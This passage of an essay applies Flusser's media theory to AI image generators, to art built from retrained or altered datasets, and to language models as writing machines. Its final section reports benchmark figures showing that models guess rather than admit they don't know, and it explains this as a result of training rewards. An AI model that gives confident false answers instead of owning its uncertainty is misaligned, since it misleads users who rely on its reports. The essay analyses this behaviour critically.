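Bayol-Thémines takes a different approach in *The darkroom*. For *Beyond the Code* (2025), he ran Stable Diffusion XL on his own equipment. He left the trained model unchanged but altered how the software generates images from it, changing the number of steps, the sampler, the amount of noise removed and the CFG scale. He wanted to stop the image somewhere between noise and a finished picture, and so "to unrealize it". The series includes a sequence about stones that have become sensors and interfaces.

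Running a model locally partly answers Cheong's worry about speed, because a downloaded model stays the same for as long as the artist wants to study it. Bayol-Thémines is still choosing among categories that programmers supplied, as Flusser might object, but this makes little difference to the result. If the software allowed 100 step counts, 100 CFG values and ten samplers, the limit for the early model would rise only from about 10^362 to 10^367, yet the added images would include half-formed ones that the usual settings avoid. A small addition to the program can therefore matter a great deal if it allows choices that ordinary users don't make.

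### Changing the training data

Other artists train a model on pictures they have chosen. Martin discusses Minne Atairu, who began the project *Igùn* in 2020. British troops invaded the Kingdom of Benin in 1897, looted its sculptures and interrupted the work of its royal bronze casters. Atairu collected photographs of the looted works from museums and from books published between 1899 and 1917, and trained a generator on them. The forms it generated suggest what the casters might have gone on to make, and she had one of them 3D-printed. Nora Al-Badri did something similar with pictures of about 10,000 Mesopotamian objects in Western museums. She found the museums' permission procedures too complicated and expensive, and went ahead without permission. Flusser treated the opacity of the black box as a means of controlling the user, but Martin points out that it helped Al-Badri against the museums,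 because nobody can easily trace which pictures went into a trained model.

In *Absent Intelligence*, Aljowaysir removes things from the data. She moved from Saudi Arabia to the United States at 13 and later looked for photographs of the places and times her ancestors had lived in. Most of what she found came from colonial travellers and commercial studios selling staged, exotic scenes. When she ran the archive pictures through image-recognition software, it labelled Bedouin men as "soldier" and "army" in photographs by the British explorer Gertrude Bell, and often failed to recognise veiled women as women.

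For *Salaf* (Ancestors), Aljowaysir used figure-detection software to cut the people out of photographs in a Getty Museum collection. She calls the result an "absent dataset", which contains about 6,000 photographs according to Gazelli Art House. She then trained StyleGAN2 on the altered pictures, according to *Salaf erasing stereotypical narratives*. The model learned from studio backdrops and landscapes with person-shaped gaps.

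This makes the bias visible, but it can't recover what the archive lacks. Aljowaysir says that in the Gulf much family history, especially women's, was passed down by word of mouth, and a model can learn from speech only after someone has recorded it. She hopes her dataset will train AI to resist Orientalist images, but so far it has done this only for a model of her own, not for the commercial models that millions of people use.

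The works by Atairu, Al-Badri and Aljowaysir depend on small models that one person can train. In Flusser's terms, these artists have stopped being functionaries and become programmers. Few people could train a large text-to-image model alone, though software such as Burkett's lets users retrain an existing one on their own pictures.

### Feedback and withdrawal

Martin concedes that artists who work with these tools may be adapting to the system more than overturning it. Giraud goes further in *Ghosts in the Machine (the Anabasis hypothesis)*, treating AI as a large complex of programs that includes science, hardware, capital and belief, so someone who outwits an image generator has affected only a small part of it. The essay's abstract in Flusser Studies calls play a "local solution". Flusser warned in 1984 that strikes, elections and revolutions would become feedback that improved the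 programs.

One of Giraud's examples is an ordinary game, Pokémon Go. Released in 2016, it sent people outdoors to hunt for imaginary creatures, and players supplied its developer with 30 billion pictures. The pictures went into a detailed virtual map of the world, which a delivery-robot company has since used. Vrainom's revisions could be put to use in the same way, since a company that runs a generator online can record which prompts failed and which image the user kept.

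Giraud therefore turns to another of Flusser's ideas, withdrawal. The model is the *Anabasis*, Xenophon's account of Greek soldiers who had to march home from deep in Persia, a retreat that was also an advance. Lenot and Gottlieb add that Giraud looks to monks and hermits, and sees withdrawal as a political necessity for people who can neither accept the situation nor fight it. These people would try to escape being seen and measured.

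The feedback argument is a strong prediction, but it doesn't show that play fails. If a company learned from Ferrão's pictures, the next user might get a happy Black bride at the first attempt. That picture would then be redundant in Flusser's sense, but the generator would serve the people it had left out better. Withdrawal has a drawback here too. Aljowaysir's difficulty was that so few pictures by the people themselves had survived. If people whom the archives already misrepresent withdraw from view, the next model will learn from the pictures that others made of them. Giraud's proposal is more attractive for people who are already widely depicted.

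### Where wishes come from, and who owns the program

In *Humanization of Objects and Objectification of Humans*, Sangwoo Park agrees that people increasingly resemble the devices they make, but complains that Flusser's theory tries to explain too much by reducing all human thoughts and attitudes to elements of apparatus programs. This complaint applies directly to people who write prompts. Ferrão is a good counterexample to Flusser's remark that the photographer can desire only what the apparatus can do. She wanted pictures that the generator did not readily produce, and she kept trying until it did. The final image had to be one that the model could produce, but her reason for wanting it came from the history of Black women in Brazil and from what the archives had left out.

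Flusser's neglect of capitalism is a more serious weakness. Lenot and Gottlieb note that his criticism leaves out business as a driver of technology, and that he thought technology had superseded politics. Jely does consider ownership, arguing that only capitalists can afford to own these apparatuses, as with the machines of the Industrial Revolution, and that they want more pictures at lower cost and advertisements fitted to each person. Jely quotes a passage from Flusser about a small group of men who have taken over the apparatuses for their own interests. But in Flusser's book, that passage states the Marxist objection he goes on to answer, so it supports Jely less than it seems to.

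Jely still has the better argument. Flux 2 has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 had under one billion three years earlier. Anyone can download either of them, so people can use a model without owning the means to train one. Flusser preferred to ask who programs a camera rather than who owns it, but the buyer of a camera did at least own it, unlike the user of an online generator. The company that programs the model also owns it, sets the price, and can replace it overnight with one that no longer produces the same picture from a carefully worked-out prompt.

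## Language models and Flusser's forecasts about machine writing

Flusser argued in *Die Schrift* (1987), translated as *Does Writing Have a Future?*, that machines would take over writing as well as picture-making. The book appeared in print and in what Hiller's *Flussers Schrift* (2022) calls an early interactive digital version.

Flusser's argument starts from the view that writers put signs in rows according to rules. He thought this ordering was mechanical, so machines would do it better. He meant "grammar machines" that would do the ordering on their own, not typewriters, where a person still picks each key. He predicted that automatic apparatuses would replace writers, that machines would supply a stream of new poems, and that readers would assemble their own texts from stored elements, with suggestions from artificial intelligence.

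### How a language model writes

To train a large language model, engineers split a huge collection of text into tokens and have a neural network predict each token from the ones before it. A training program compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the network slightly so that the actual token would have scored higher. The network learns grammar without being given its rules, and it also learns many facts, because both improve its predictions.

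When the model writes, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a text begins "Flusser was born in" and only three continuations are possible. "Prague" has a score of 2, "1920" has 1 and "Brazil" has 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The software picks one at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A temperature of 0.5 would raise "Prague" to 87 percent and cut "Brazil" to under 2, while a higher temperature would make the unlikely words more probable.

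Companies then train the model further by rewarding answers that people rate highly and, in mathematics and programming, answers that pass automated checks. The model still writes one token at a time, but the token it gives the highest probability is no longer simply the one most likely to come next on a typical web page.

### Writers, poets and readers

Flusser wrote that writers "can be replaced by automatic apparatuses in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Raley and Samolsky, *Does AI Have a Future?*, 2023). This has happened for much routine prose. The summary of Ulrich Richtmeyer's essay in *Flusser Studies* lists marketing copy, job applications and meeting minutes among the texts that language models now write convincingly.

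Flusser was less accurate about how machines would write. He expected them to apply the rules of writing, but language models learned from examples. He did allow that machines might improve, calling those of his day "too stupid (perhaps only for the time being)" to decode letters. Lenot and Gottlieb say that "artificial intelligence" in this book mainly means automated combination that produces grammatical sentences with an approximate meaning. Their description comes close to fitting an early chatbot, but they wrote it after seeing one.

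Flusser also expected machines to write "better, faster, and more varied history than we ever did". A language model can produce a dozen accounts of the same war in a minute, so "faster" and "more varied" have come true. It is less clear that the accounts are "better", because the model depends on witnesses and archives for its facts.

Raley and Samolsky cite Flusser's forecast about poems as evidence that he expected machines to be creative, but they end the quotation at "a continuous program of new poems". In the passage that Lenot collected, the sentence continues "in keeping with their programs". In full, the forecast makes the poetry machine resemble the camera, which also produces new things that its program already allows. Language models fit this description well. The same request yields a different poem each time because the software picks tokens at random, but anyone who asks for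 fifty will notice how alike they are. However, Flusser seems to have imagined something like a radio channel, whereas people mostly get poems from language models by asking for them.

Flusser's future reader sits at a screen connected to stores of information. Flusser wrote, "It is the reader himself who actually produces the intended information." The reader does this using methods that artificial intelligence suggests or criteria of his own. Raley and Samolsky see this as an anticipation of the internet. They leave out Flusser's parenthetical explanation that these suggested methods are "currently called 'menus'", so he had something fairly modest in mind.

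Flusser's *A New Way of Reading called Computing*, an excerpt from the same book, gives the theory behind this reader. Earlier readers tried to work out what a text meant. The new reader assumes that there is no meaning to find, picks the text apart into grains as a hen pecks at corn, and assembles the grains into something meaningful. With a chatbot, the model takes over the picking apart and assembling, and the reader reads finished paragraphs from top to bottom, as earlier readers did. A reader who keeps asking follow-up questions takes back some of the work, but one who accepts the first answer does less than someone using a library catalogue did in 1987.

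Flusser was wrong to think that artificial intelligences forget easily. Unlike deleting a file, removing one poem from a trained model without damaging anything else is hard, because the poem isn't stored in any single place in the network.

### A writing machine in an age of images

These forecasts are part of a larger one about post-history. Flusser thought that each way of recording the world shapes how people think. Readers follow a line from beginning to end, so they learn to see events as a chain of causes running from past to future. "History is a function of writing", he wrote. Viewers can take in a picture all at once and start anywhere. If technical images replaced writing, he expected the sense of living in history to fade along with the habit of reading lines.

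In a chapter whose page proofs are dated July 2021, before ChatGPT's release, Raley and Samolsky point out that artificial intelligence has two roles in Flusser's late work. It is a writing machine that will outdo every human author, and it is also the most advanced instrument of the image culture that is supposed to replace writing. By taking over the writing of history, it releases people into a world where history no longer organises their thinking. Raley and Samolsky attribute part of this tension to Flusser's wavering over whether such machines are intelligent or merely run fixed programs very fast.

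Chatbots have made the paradox more obvious. The technology that Flusser expected to replace writing now produces enormous quantities of text, and people even generate images by describing them in words.

Marburger, in *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence(s) with Vilém Flusser*, suggests the term "techno-texts", which offers a way to fit machine writing into Flusser's theory. A language model stores the relations between tokens as lists of numbers that few people can inspect. Its output looks like an ordinary letter or essay but, like a technical image, comes from an apparatus built on scientific texts. If that origin is what matters, a machine can belong to the new culture and still write. This reading requires giving up Flusser's claim that pictures would replace lines of writing.

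Raley and Samolsky defend Flusser in another way. They concede his "oracular tone" but see him more as an archaeologist or analyst of codes than as a prophet. He traced the word "writing" back to scratching and engraving, considered clay tablets as objects, and analyzed the sense of time that comes with arranging signs in a line. His forecasts extend the pattern he found, predicting that technical images will displace history as writing displaced myth.

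This is a fair account of how he worked, but it doesn't make his conclusion correct. One earlier case is weak evidence for a pattern, and even in that case people kept making pictures after they learned to write. If writing doesn't end, an analysis of codes that concludes it will is mistaken, whatever tone its author took.

### Linear machines and linear thought

In *Most-Historical Apparatus* (2026), Gottlieb denies that linear thought is ending. Computers work through routines, loops and decision trees, in which each step causes the next. Software produces a chatbot's answer through a vast number of such steps, branching and running at great speed, though the answer may seem to come out of nowhere. Gottlieb calls the post-historical condition "most-historical" as well, because the old causal logic is built into everything people use.

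Gottlieb describes the models as searching forward and backward from a word, a technical error that helps the essay's case. Some language models do learn like that, but GPT models predict each token only from the tokens before it, so they are more linear than Gottlieb says.

But Flusser was writing about how lines of text affect the people who read them, so the argument answers a claim he didn't make. A games console also carries out its instructions in order, but its users don't acquire a sense of history from that. The essay's abstract places the apparent non-linearity at "the level of experience", where Flusser had already located post-history. Gottlieb does establish the narrower but useful point that anyone who wants to understand or regulate these systems still has to reason about causes, even if their users no longer do.

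Gottlieb also considers who decides when a model stops writing. Computation costs money, so the owner sets the limit, and Gottlieb calls the boundary between generation and output political. Companies do cap the length of answers, but a model normally ends an answer by predicting a special token that means "stop", and it learned when to do so from the examples its makers trained it on. The makers do have power over when a model stops, but they exercise it during training, earlier than Gottlieb suggests.

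Gottlieb's explanation of political bias has a similar problem. Gottlieb tried ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Kimi, found a liberal, anti-communist tendency in all of them, and attributed it to Wikipedia. But Wikipedia made up only about 3 percent of the training mix for GPT-3, according to OpenAI's 2020 paper on that model, and companies also train their models directly in how to talk about politics.

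### Hesitation

In *Zögernde Intelligenz* ("hesitating intelligence"), Richtmeyer looks for the difference between human and machine writing in the time writing takes. Doubting a word, crossing it out or doing nothing for a day can improve a text. Flusser called writing "asthmatic" because the hand can run ahead of thought and the writer has to keep stopping for breath. He held that critical thinking happens in those pauses. Richtmeyer's own example is remembering, between the fifth and sixth drafts of the essay, Wittgenstein's advice that philosophers should greet each other with "Take your time!"

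Richtmeyer grants that models also work in many steps and loops, but says they can't look at their work from outside. Current models draft, check and correct at length before they answer, so revision alone no longer distinguishes them from human writers.

The essay holds up better on the role of the reader. For Flusser, a text is half finished until a reader completes it, and writing addressed to a machine is programming. Richtmeyer fears that people will give instructions to models and have other models summarise the results, so that nobody completes the texts. In that case writing would end in a way Flusser didn't foresee, with more text than ever and hardly anyone reading it.

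### Can a program surprise anyone?

Marburger makes the strongest claim against machine creativity. Artists from Leonardo to the Dadaists valued chance because a work its maker could fully foresee would contain nothing new. Flusser similarly described creativity as inserting "noises", or foreign elements, into an existing context. A program can only imitate this. Frieder Nake later admitted that the randomness in early computer drawings was "calculated chance" and so not chance. Marburger concludes that "calculated processes simply preclude surprises", however large the dataset, and that art made this way will have no art-historical significance.

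Mathematics is a good place to test this, because experts can agree on whether a result is correct and know what they had expected. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had put forward in 2002. The conjecture concerns networks of variables in which each variable's value determines its neighbours' values. Some assignment of values may satisfy nearly all the links in a network, or every assignment may fail nearly all of them. The conjecture states that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. It follows that for many practical optimisation problems, even a slight improvement on the standard approximations is also NP-hard.

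The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In another case, Quanta Magazine reports that AI discovered an object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. Yuen (2026) opens *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* with "Wow" and describes an AI result on a problem that had taken up a couple of years of graduate school.

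If a surprise is something that well-informed people did not see coming, programs produce surprises. Marburger argues that a calculated process may look unexpected from outside without being so "on an ontological level". The proof did follow from the model, the prompt and the random numbers, but that does not settle whether a program can be creative. If a company drew its random numbers from physical noise, such as the heat in a circuit, the choice of tokens would involve as much real chance as Leonardo's stained walls, yet hardly anyone would think the poems had become more creative. Determinism is an awkward test for people as well, since a painter's brain may also be a physical mechanism.

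Marburger also says that language models hold only "internal dialogues", relating stored pieces of information to one another, whereas Flusser hoped for dialogue between participants who know different things. Moshkovitz's judgement counts against the claim that models only relate stored information, because nobody had written the new construction down for the model to retrieve. Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, describes mathematicians who built a counterexample almost entirely by themselves but were inspired by an earlier refutation by GPT. That looks very much like the kind of dialogue Flusser wanted.

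Marburger could reply that people still choose the questions. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's Astra model was not "posing interesting new conjectures" or building new branches of mathematics. Yet Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) had already reported cases in which algorithms formulated a conjecture and proved it. The reply therefore depends on whether such conjectures count as interesting, and on what one model had done by the time Brown spoke.

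A better reply is that Marburger was writing about art. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a model can make any number of attempts and keep the one that works, but a poem can't be checked that way. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture doesn't show that a program can write a poem that people will want to read in fifty years. Marburger's claim about art may well be right, but the general rule that programs exclude surprise can no longer support it.

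### What hallucinations reveal

The industry says a language model "hallucinates" when it produces a false statement as fluently as a true one. In the example above, the software would write about once in eleven attempts that Flusser was born in Brazil, and the sentence would look normal.

In *Hallucinations techno-imaginaires*, Philipson, Lenot and Geuer object to the word "hallucination" because it makes the machine seem human and its mistakes seem like charming oddities, but they think the mistakes are valuable. On their account, hallucinations let people glimpse a model's statistical biases and its built-in ideas of what is normal, just as Flusser's experimental photographers exposed the limits of the camera's program. Artists who provoke such errors on purpose are therefore playing against the apparatus. Philipson and colleagues take encouragement from Tratnik's remark that such errors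 may come close to invention.

The way language models write gives this some support. The same procedure produces true and false sentences. It selects for a good continuation, and no separate step looks up the facts unless the company has added a search tool or something similar. Hallucinations therefore come from the system's normal operation, much as blurred photographs come from a camera's.

But similar language models hallucinate at different rates, which suggests that hallucinations don't simply reveal how the models are built. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often, when they can't answer correctly, they guess instead of admitting that they don't know. It reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave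 rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for its Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures leave out the questions a model gets right. If two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, one that guesses on 59 percent of the rest gives about 24 wrong answers, and one that guesses on 4 percent gives one or two. The comparison is rough because the real models differ in how much they know and ran at different effort settings, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

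Much of it probably comes from what the makers reward. Suppose that in training a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that is right with probability p gains on average by answering whenever

p > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should make any guess that has some chance of being right. If the penalty is three points, it should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. Companies can therefore train similar networks to behave very differently, depending on whether they want a product that sounds helpful or one that is cautious.

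Language models can make things up because they work by predicting the next token, but how often they do so depends in large part on their makers' decisions. This fits Flusser's wide sense of "apparatus", which includes the company, better than it fits the approach of Philipson and colleagues, who look for the structure inside the model. Philipson and colleagues also say that companies repair hallucinations as soon as they detect them, which is hard to believe when a leading model still guesses on 59 percent of the questions it can't answer.

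A single hallucination also reveals little. An invented footnote looks exactly like a real one, so only a reader who looks for the book will discover the error, whereas a seven-fingered hand shows at once that something has gone wrong in an image generator.
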